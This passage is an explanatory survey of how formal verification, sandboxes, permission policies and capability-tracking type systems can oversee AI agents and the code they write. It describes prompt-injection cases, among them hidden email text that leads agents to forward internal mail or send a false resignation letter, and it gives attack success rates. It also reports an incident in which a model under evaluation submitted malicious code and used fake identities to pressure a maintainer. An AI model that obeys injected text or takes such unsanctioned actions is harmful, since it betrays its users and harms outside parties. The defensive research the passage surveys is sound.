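# Formal methods and programming language research for the oversight of AI agents and AI-written code

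## What formal methods prove, and where a learned model fits

Formal methods are techniques for stating exactly what a program must do and for proving, in a way that a machine can check, that the program does it. Programming language research, a related field, designs the languages in which people write programs and the rules by which a computer can reject a faulty program before running it. Both fields developed around software that people wrote line by line. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and that nobody can read as instructions. Such models now write a great deal of code and operate email accounts, browsers and company databases, so researchers have begun to ask how many of the techniques from both fields still work when one part of the system is learned.

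### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification states exactly what a program must or must not do, so that someone can check the program against it. For example, a small filter might receive a list of email recipients and remove everyone outside the company. Its specification needs two clauses. Every address in the output must belong to the company, and every company address in the input must also appear in the output. With only the first clause, a filter that deletes every address would count as correct.

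A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the specification. Suppose the programmer wrote the filter to keep any address containing the company's domain name. The filter will pass a hundred tests on ordinary addresses but still let through an address where an attacker has put the company's domain name in front of their own. Formal verification means a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets its specification on every input covered. The proof works on the program's text and treats the input as an unknown, so it covers lists of every length and content. An attempt to verify the faulty filter would fail at the step from "contains the company's domain" to "belongs to the company", because the first does not imply the second.

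Every such proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For the filter, this includes the specification (somebody had to decide what "belongs to the company" means), the tool that checks the proof, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, and the computer. Verification shortens the list of things to trust and makes it explicit, but never eliminates it.

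A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the property it checks. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others don't. A sound checker for such a property must therefore reject some programs that satisfy it, if the checker always gives an answer. The proof uses the halting problem, the older result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever finishes. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will email a stranger, we could take any program that sends no mail and add a last line that emails a stranger. The new program would email a stranger exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem.

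A sound checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject some good programs. Typically, such a program has a forbidden operation in a branch that never runs, but the checker cannot prove that the branch never runs. Tool designers can avoid some of these rejections by letting the checker stop without an answer after a time limit, or by asking a person to help with the proof. They can also abandon soundness, as many bug-finding tools do, and accept that some bad programs get through. For oversight, a sound checker is usually better, because having to rewrite a good program does less harm than losing the guarantee that no bad program is accepted.

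### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as an assistant sending mail outside the company. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who writes in getting a reply.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its standard mathematical form. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

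- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. No finite part of an execution can show that a liveness property has been violated, because the required event could still happen later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property contains every execution except those that are in this safety property but not in P. For example, total correctness, which requires a program to finish with the right answer, combines the safety property "never finishes with a wrong answer" with the liveness property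 "finishes".

Safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches a given point, and shows that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of unread messages.

This matters for agents because ordinary software can enforce many safety properties on a component without modeling how it works. The software checks each proposed action and blocks the bad ones, but it has no comparable way to make the component produce a good one. For example, a program can guarantee that an assistant stops after twenty steps, but whether the customer has a sensible reply by then depends on the language model. Guarantees about agents are therefore mostly safety properties. An agent that does nothing satisfies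 nearly all of them, so a safety proof is little evidence of a system's worth unless someone also measures how much useful work the system still does.

One important requirement, that the contents of the salary file do not influence what the assistant sends out, fits neither class. Checking it requires comparing two executions that differ only in the salary file. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties and usually use them to state the goals of information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks flows that a policy forbids.

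### The tools

Type checkers apply a type system, a set of rules that classify values and operations, and reject mismatches before a program runs. They are fast, and most programmers use one daily. Model checkers explore every state that a simplified description of a system, called a model, can reach. If a state breaks the specification, they print the steps that led to it. This kind of model is not learned. Automated verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus for Rust, and SPARK for a subset of Ada, take code annotated with conditions and invariants, turn it into formulas, and pass these to a solver, which proves most of them without human help. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, let people write and check proofs of almost any mathematical statement. A small part of the software, called the proof kernel, accepts or rejects each proof.

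More expressive tools have traditionally required more labour, and proof assistants required the most. AI has quickly reduced that labour. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

### One turn of an agent's loop

An agent is a language model in a loop that calls tools and receives their results. The model only turns text into more text. The agent framework, which is conventional software, runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into tool calls. For example, an assistant might have one tool that reads the user's inbox and another that sends a message, and the user might ask it for a summary of the morning's mail.

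The framework first assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the two tools and the user's request. It passes this text to the model, which produces a short structured output that names the inbox tool. The framework parses the output, queries the mail server and gets back, say, twelve messages. It appends these to the text and runs the model again. This time the model may produce the summary, which ends the loop. It may instead produce another tool call with a recipient and a message body, and the framework will send that message.

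Prompt injection enters when the framework appends the twelve messages. It consists of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text to that inbox, and the text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives nearly the same example, in which hidden text in an email asks for the last month of internal messages, and an agent that only had to summarise the inbox forwards them to the attacker. The mail server delivered the mail, the framework executed a well-formed call, and the model continued a text, so no component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

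Attackers already send phishing emails that carry a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found such emails, with the instructions hidden in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters. *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* (eWeek) describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which a browser agent was asked to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

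Researchers often measure defences on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues built it by combining 97 user tasks with 27 injected attacks within four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), which gave 629 test cases. It had more than 900 by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

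### What attack rates can establish

Developers have trained their models to resist these attacks, with real success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so these rates are closer to an upper limit for one-shot attacks than to a forecast. Newer models do better still. Anthropic reported that, on a later benchmark built from such competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks.

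The same document shows how much such a number depends on the attacker. When an automated attacker that had trained on earlier Claude models made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 31 of them. Adding detectors that scan incoming content for injected instructions reduced the count to 18. Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, and real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known target. Both results concern one model doing one kind of work.

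A test in which every attack fails can still miss a vulnerability. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's browser agent resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios of one test. An attack that works 2% of the time would also fail in 129 independent trials about 7% of the time, and attackers need not limit themselves to the inputs the testers chose. OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". That may be too pessimistic about how often attacks will succeed, but it is right about the limits of the evidence, because no number of failed attacks can prove that every input is safe.

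### What one can check, and what the guarantee rests on

A proof about an AI system can cover the software around the model, the code the model writes, or the neural network itself.

The framework, tools and permission rules around the model are conventional code, so the usual methods apply. For example, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves in Dafny that one small framework obeys its policy for every action a model could return. The trusted base includes the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, the short piece of code that hands over the model's actions, and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. It does not include the model, its prompt or its training.

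A checker can treat code written by a model like any other program. Mascellino mentions one of the cases Barracuda described, in which poisoned web documentation could make a coding assistant insert a line that leaks passwords. A sound checker for leaks would reject that program without any information about whether or how someone had fooled the model.

The network is also a kind of program, a very long series of arithmetic operations, so in principle one can prove things about it. In practice this is difficult because the network is so large and because a requirement like "ignore instructions from strangers" has no exact specification.

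The useful question about any method, then, is whether its guarantee covers every output the model could give or depends on how the model behaves. A framework that blocks mail to anyone outside the user's address book does so whether the model is honest, confused or controlled by an attacker. If the developer has instead trained the model to ignore instructions in email, the protection is only as good as the training, and proving that it works would require facts about the weights. Learned detectors have the same limitation, even though they sit outside the model.

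Guarantees also differ in how strongly they have been established. Moon and Varshney rank sandboxes, environments that limit a running program's access to files, network and other resources, as giving only "empirical" assurance, because engineers audit them rather than prove them correct. That ranking is fair, but a sandbox's restrictions are meant to hold whatever the model outputs, and any flaw in them is a conventional software bug, which engineers can find and fix without knowing anything about the model.

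A proof that covers every output can also miss some harms. In one of the Barracuda cases, hidden text in an invoice told the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. The attack needs no forbidden tool call, because an employee reads the misleading summary and wires the money. A rule about which messages the assistant may send would not stop this attack. A rule that summaries must be accurate would, but nobody knows how to state it precisely enough to prove that the assistant follows it.

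## Sandboxes and permission policies

Suppose an assistant that can run code reads a web page containing injected instructions, then writes a script that reads the user's private login key and sends it to a stranger's server. A sandbox should block either the file access or the network connection, without anyone having to read the script or know anything about the model that wrote it. Engineers can build a sandbox in several ways, and each relies on different components working correctly.

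### One script, four kinds of sandbox

An ordinary operating system already isolates programs from one another. The processor runs them in a restricted mode, in which they cannot directly operate the disk or the network card or touch each other's memory. To open the key file, the script has to make a system call, which passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the account running the script may read the file, and returns either a handle to the file or an error. But an agent often runs under the user's own account, which is allowed to read the key, so this check does not stop the script. Container software such as Docker adds another restriction by using a Linux feature called namespaces to give the script its own view of the machine. If the developer has put only a project folder in that view, the script cannot open the key.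 If the view has no network connection, the request to the stranger's server fails too. These protections depend on the whole kernel working correctly and on the developer having put the right things in the view.

System-call filtering prevents a program from reaching parts of the kernel. The developer attaches a small filter to the process, and the kernel runs it before handling each call. The filter checks the call and the plain numbers passed with it, then lets the call through, returns an error or kills the process. A filter that refuses every call to open a network connection will stop the script's request before it reaches any networking code. Filters are much worse at protecting a particular file, because the path is text in the program's own memory, which Linux's filter, seccomp, cannot read. The protection depends on the correctness of the filter and all the kernel code behind the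 calls it permits.

A lightweight virtual machine gives the script its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker starts a machine with little more than a virtual disk and a virtual network card. The script's system call goes to the guest kernel, which searches a disk that has never held the key. A network request leaves the guest as a packet on the virtual card, and software on the host forwards or drops it. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs a second flaw in the processor's virtualization features, the host's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), or the program that imitates the disk and network card. This layer depends on those parts, which expose much less to an attacker than a full set of system calls does, although Firecracker's hypervisor is itself part of the host's Linux kernel.

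WebAssembly, an instruction format that web browsers and some servers run, has no instruction for making a system call. A WebAssembly program can only compute, use its own block of memory, and call functions the host program has supplied. Every memory address is an offset from the start of the block, and the runtime stops the program if an offset goes past the end. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program cannot even try to open one. If the host supplies a function meant to open files in a single folder, that restriction depends on the check inside the function. The trusted base therefore includes the supplied functions, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and the processor, which must not leak memory contents through timing. The confinement protects only the host, so a bug can still corrupt the program's own data inside the block.

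Production sandboxes often combine these layers, so that a single flaw is less likely to be enough for an attacker.

### A proved kernel and an unproved one

The kernel is the largest trusted part in most of these designs, and researchers have shown that a small one can be proved correct. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to complete the first proof of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools it needed. AI models could not write proofs then, so a similar project should take far fewer person-years today.

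The proof is a refinement, which shows that every step of a concrete system is allowed by a simpler abstract one. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each system call may do and proved that the C code never does anything else. The specification allows no crashes or buffer overruns, so the covered code has none. Later security proofs built on the specification showed that, in a correctly configured system, a program can change only the data it has permission to change and cannot learn data it has no permission to read. seL4 represents these permissions as capabilities, which are unforgeable values that let their holder perform a particular action.

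These results assume that the hardware behaves as the proof models it. The original proof covered one type of ARM processor with a single core. It assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly and the code that manages the processor's caches were correct, and that devices such as network cards do not overwrite memory on their own. It did not cover information leaks through timing. The kernel is small because it leaves out services such as file systems and networking. These run on top of seL4 as ordinary programs, so the kernel's proof alone would not rule out the file server handing over the user's key.

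Most agent sandboxes run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one machine runs only part of them. Linux keeps file systems and networking inside the kernel, where one flaw can undermine everything else. In April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed such a flaw, Copy Fail, which let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. The University of Toronto's notice *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the flaw to a kernel version from 2017 and warns that it affects most Linux distributions, including those on machines that host containers. UCLA listed Ubuntu, Red Hat, Amazon Linux and SUSE among those affected. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, the kernel's developers committed a fix nine days after Theori's report, but some major distributions had not shipped it when the flaw became public.

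A container gives little protection against a flaw like this, because the script and the host share a kernel. A system-call filter helps only if it blocks the calls the attack needs. In a virtual machine, the attacker would gain control of the guest but not the host. Theori found Copy Fail partly with an AI-assisted scanning tool, so developers should expect that capable agents can find similar flaws from inside their own sandboxes.

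### Rules on each tool call

Even a perfect sandbox operates only on files, network addresses and packets. An email assistant needs a connection to its mail server, and the kernel cannot distinguish a reply to a colleague from a copy of the inbox sent to an attacker over that connection. The agent framework can, because each tool call it receives has the recipient in a named field. A permission policy is a list of rules that software applies to these tool calls.

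*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent tries to comply by calling the email-sending tool. Progent checks the call's arguments against the rules for that tool, taking rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. Here the policy allows reading 20 recent emails and sending Slack messages to the user's own account, but it has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call by default and returns an error message to the agent. The agent then posts the summary.

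The right policy depends on the task. An agent needs to send email if the user wants to update a colleague, but not if the user wants a summary of unread mail. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before any outside content arrives, and propose changes as the agent learns more. Injected text could influence these proposals, so Progent checks each one with Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Let Φ(P, t, v) mean that under policy P, no "forbid" rule matches a call to tool t with arguments v, and at least one "allow" rule does. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

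Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v) for every t and v.

The solver searches for a call that the proposed policy P′ allows and the current policy P does not. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change expands the policy and needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, whatever the policy-writing model proposes.

With GPT-4o as the model, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many user tasks as without the defence. However, they ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check restricts nothing in that setting, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. When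 a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to do.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that injected text may loosen Progent's policy through these updates, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver check resolves the first objection if somebody reviews the policy expansions. The second still stands, because the initial policy may grant too much and the solver cannot detect this. It only compares each proposed policy with the one in force.

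Stronger models resist more of the attacks in such benchmarks on their own, so a policy prevents fewer. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. A policy's main advantage over a well-trained model is that it blocks a forbidden call no matter how many times an attacker tries.

### Rules that inspect code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule takes effect before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user for confirmation if not. Other responses stop the agent, perform a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider gives no guarantee, since it may choose the same action again.

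The check can also be weak. Software can compare a single value, such as a recipient, with a list, but some AgentSpec rules inspect whole Python programs for signs of danger, such as a command that deletes files. By Rice's theorem, no such check can be perfect, and an attacker can often hide a deletion from a search for the usual command.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and wrote rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, in line with the published figure of over 90%. The reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The rules did worst on code that leaks secrets through side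 channels such as timing, where they flagged 3 of 25 programs.

In a simulated household, where an agent might be told to pour water on a laptop, the rules stopped every hazardous task. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, while an agent's whole run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, and these caught 87.26% of the risky code in a separate set of cases. Some rules were too specific, protecting the system files named in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent dangerous spills that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

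### Checking a policy before deployment

A policy with dozens of rules can have consequences that its author did not intend. Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, allows software to find many of them in advance (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A Cedar request names a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and some context, such as the time. Each rule permits or forbids a class of requests. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

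Cedar has no general loops and its rules have no side effects, so it cannot express arbitrary programs and Rice's theorem does not apply. Cutler and colleagues could therefore translate its policies into formulas that a solver can always decide. Group membership made this difficult because the translation has to rule out impossible arrangements, such as two teams that each belong to the other, and the solver might be unable to decide a formula about all possible teams. The translation therefore rules out these arrangements only among the users, teams and resources that a policy mentions, which Cutler and colleagues proved is enough.

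The running example is a to-do list application in which any user may create lists and view their own, except that interns may not create lists. Suppose a developer merges the two rules into one and uses the solver to check whether the new policy ever gives a different result from the old one. The solver finds a counterexample in which an intern called Aaron can no longer view his own lists, because the developer applied the exception to both actions. If the solver finds no difference, the policies agree on every well-formed request. Such checks took an average of 75.1 milliseconds on the example policies.

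A company could use the same method to check whether its assistant's policy ever permits an email to an outside address. The answer would cover every call the model could make, and the company wouldn't need to test the model. It would still depend on the solver, on Cedar's implementation, and on the framework sending every call to Cedar with the correct details. Cutler and colleagues proved key properties of Cedar in Lean, but wrote the working version in Rust and compared it with the Lean version on random inputs. This process uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. In 2024, they had a paper proof that the translation into formulas was correct and were still writing the machine-checked proof.

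### Deriving permissions from the task

Several projects in 2026 have tried to automate the writing of rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a model generate Cedar policies from an agent's standing instructions, its tool definitions and an organisation's policy documents. Conventional code first turns the tool definitions into a schema, a list of the names and types that rules may use, so that Cedar's validator can reject a rule about a tool that does not exist. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide a model as it writes policies. These checks catch badly formed rules, and they catch rules that violate a requirement if someone has stated it exactly. Without such a requirement, they cannot catch a well-formed rule that grants too much access.

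The *Sapien* (2026) policy language describes whole sequences of tool calls. A rule can require that an agent look up a customer's address before sending a parcel, and that the parcel go to that address. Sapien permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of some permitted sequence, so it enforces a safety property. Policies may also contain gaps that a generated policy fills during the task, and conditions in ordinary language that a language model judges. A guarantee that depends on such a condition is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

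*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes restricting where each part of an agent's tool call may come from. For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a code repository. Text from the PDFs may appear in the report, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, a conventional checker finds no matching words in the user's request and denies the call. A language model proposes the permissions for each task, but the checker ensures they never exceed what the user authorised.

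IntentCap, a system by Zheng and colleagues, accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they treated all sources of text as equally trusted, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 actions that it should have denied, which shows that most of the protection comes from separating the sources. However, replaying recorded events is an easier test than facing an attacker who adapts, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent. The code that labels each input with its source is also part of the trusted base.

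### Harm through permitted actions

A permitted call can still do damage, as with the fake payment details in the invoice summary. The policy in the Progent example allows a Slack message to the user with any text, including a false summary. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. They also dropped two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because booking the wrong hotel takes the same kind of call as booking the right one. The 1.0% success rate therefore doesn't cover attacks that can succeed using only calls the task already needs.

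Sandboxes have the same weakness. An agent allowed only to download web pages can still leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered the problem in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had isolated the agents in virtual machines but left internet access on so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

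No agent escaped from its virtual machine or tried to. The sandbox enforced the restrictions that AISI had chosen, so running it on a verified kernel would have made no difference. A rule that let agents download from the code-hosting site GitHub but not submit anything would have blocked the malicious code, provided that agents had no other route to the site. AISI has since begun to build finer network controls and now requires evaluators to justify internet access. AISI wrote in its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that a test environment has to stop a model from doing harm even when it acts in ways nobody anticipated. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

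## Capabilities tracked by the type system

A sandbox applies one set of permissions to everything inside it. Suppose an assistant must summarise a confidential contract, and its language model runs on another company's servers. The assistant needs permission to read the contract and to contact the servers. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a sandbox that grants both permissions cannot stop the assistant from sending the contract to the servers, because it allows each step. To prevent the leak, the code that handles the contract must have no network access while the rest of the program keeps it. A programming language can enforce this if programs act on the outside world only through capabilities and the type system records where each capability can go.

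### Permissions that travel with references

Most operating systems attach permissions to a user's account and give all of them to every program the user starts. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the example of Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score in one file. But it runs with permission to delete the user's files and read the user's email, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the game can do both.

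Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966 as an alternative. The object-capability model, which Miller's thesis develops, applies the idea to the values in a program. Code can act only through the references it holds. It may create a new object or receive a reference from other code, but it cannot make a reference from a name or number. Solitaire would start with references to its window and its score file, and would have no way to request access to the mailbox.

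Miller illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The first, `cp`, receives two file names as text, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With the second, `cat`, the user's shell can open both files and pass the open files to `cat`, which then needs no other access. Most agent tools work like `cp`. The model outputs a path or an address as text, and the agent framework looks it up using the user's permissions.

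This arrangement leads to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, but the compiler had no way to indicate that it was acting for the user.

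Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of permission to use, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another reference for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to that file to pass. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion, since the framework has the user's permissions and a stranger's text can influence which file or recipient the model names.

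### Capture sets

Capabilities alone do not solve the contract problem, because a function can hold references that are hidden from its callers. A function passed in for "formatting" the contract might also hold a network connection, and the code that receives it has no way to check. The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that records such references in the function's type.

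Suppose `out` is a capability for writing to one file. A function that takes some text and writes it to that file has the type `String ->{out} Unit`. `String` is the type of the input, `Unit` means the function returns nothing useful, and `{out}` is the capture set, which lists every capability the function may use. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces after the arrow, has an empty capture set and is called pure. It can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or change anything else outside itself. A double arrow, as in `String => Unit`, permits any capabilities.

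The compiler works out the capture set from the function's body and compares it with the set that the surrounding code allows. Write T^C for a type T with capture set C. The rule is:

T^C is acceptable where T^D is expected if each capability in C belongs to D or derives only from capabilities that D covers.

A pure function is therefore acceptable everywhere, while a function that uses `out` is acceptable only where `out` is allowed. Wrapping a capability in another object does not hide it. If a program builds a logger from `out` and a console, the logger's type lists both, so a function that uses the logger cannot be typed as pure. The capture set is an upper limit on what the function may use, so capture checking, like other sound checks, rejects some harmless programs.

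*What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to prove that a small model language with these rules is sound and that its capabilities stay within their scope. Earlier attempts to extend capture checking to collections of capabilities had several soundness errors. Xu and colleagues also converted Scala's standard collections library by changing less than 5% of its roughly 30,000 lines. Their Lean proof does not cover the Scala compiler, so a compiler bug could still let a bad program through.

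### Two rejected programs

Odersky and colleagues wrap secret data in a type called `Classified`. The wrapper has a method, `map`, that applies a function to the secret and wraps the result. It accepts only pure functions. Suppose an agent writes the following code, where `out` is again a capability for writing to an ordinary file:

```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("login.key")
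key.map(k => k.length)               // accepted
key.map(k => { out.write(k); k })    // rejected
```

The function in the second line only computes the key's length. Its type is `String -> Int`, with an empty capture set, so the compiler accepts it. The result has type `Classified[Int]`, so even the length stays wrapped. The function in the third line writes the key to the file and then returns the key. The compiler finds `out` in the body and infers the type `String ->{out} String`. But `map` requires an empty capture set, so the compiler reports an error. The compiler checks the whole snippet before any of it runs, so the program never opens the key file. The agent has no other way to unwrap the key, because revealing it requires a capability that the agent does not have.

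The other example concerns a capability that should be temporary. A function called `requestFileSystem` takes the name of a folder and a block of code, gives the block a file-system capability for that folder, and returns whatever the block returns. An agent might try to keep the access for later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

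The block returns a new function that reads the file only when called, perhaps long after the permission should have ended. This function has type `() ->{fs} String` because its body uses `fs`. The definition of `requestFileSystem` gives the block's result a type T, which has to make sense outside the block, where the name `fs` does not exist, so T cannot include `fs` in its capture set. The compiler cannot leave `fs` out either, because a function that uses `fs` cannot be used where the type requires one that does not. No choice of T works, so the compiler rejects the program. If the block instead reads the file immediately and returns the text, T is `String`, which holds no capability, and the compiler accepts the program.

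### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built these ideas into a system called TACIT. An agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools, and sends it snippets of Scala. TACIT compiles each snippet, runs it if the compiler accepts it, and returns the output or the error messages. Snippets can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library. The compiler ensures that a file-system capability stays inside its block, but the library makes some checks while the snippet runs, such as whether each requested path is inside the permitted folder.

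Ordinary Scala has features that can bypass the type system, such as casts that assert a value's type without checking it, and reflection, which finds and calls methods by name at run time. TACIT compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", which bans these features. Safe mode also restricts the code to libraries that the compiler has checked in the same way or that a person has marked as safe. An error message could contain part of a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret.

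Many tasks require a language model to read the secret text. TACIT provides a second model for this, which can run on the user's own machine. It takes classified text and returns classified text. In the contract example, the hosted model writes a program that fetches the contracts, compares them, has the local model summarise the differences and saves the summary. The hosted model never receives the contracts or the summary. If the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the hosted model gets only the placeholder `Classified(****)`. The wrapper persists across turns, so a follow-up question cannot unwrap the text.

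The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, the software that runs the compiled code, and the local model. It excludes the hosted model, which Odersky and colleagues assume may cooperate fully with an attacker. The local model has to be trusted in a limited sense. Secrecy depends on the conventional software that runs it, which must keep no record of the text and send it nowhere else. But the accuracy of the model's summaries depends on its weights, and instructions hidden in a contract could still make it write a false summary.

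Two parts of this trusted base deserve particular caution. When Odersky and colleagues published their results, proofs existed for the underlying type system, but nobody had proved that safe mode as a whole provides its guarantees. The compiler also relies on the types that people give to library functions, and these can be wrong. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities*, found an example in `Try`, a standard Scala type that runs some code and stores either its result or the exception it threw. The library declared the stored value pure, but retrieving the result later may throw the exception again, which uses a capability for throwing exceptions.

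Capture sets could not express the correct type for `Try`, because they could list individual capabilities but not kinds of capability. Pham and colleagues added classifiers, which are tags arranged in a tree. The new type for `Try` keeps only the original code's capabilities that are tagged as control flow. A type can also exclude a tag. For example, Scala's `Future` runs code on another thread, so it now accepts code with any capabilities except those tied to the current thread. Excluding a tag also excludes every tag below it in the tree, including tags that other programmers add later. A library for agents could use the same notation to accept code that does anything except use the network. Pham and colleagues proved in Lean that their extended model language is sound.

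### What the experiments measured

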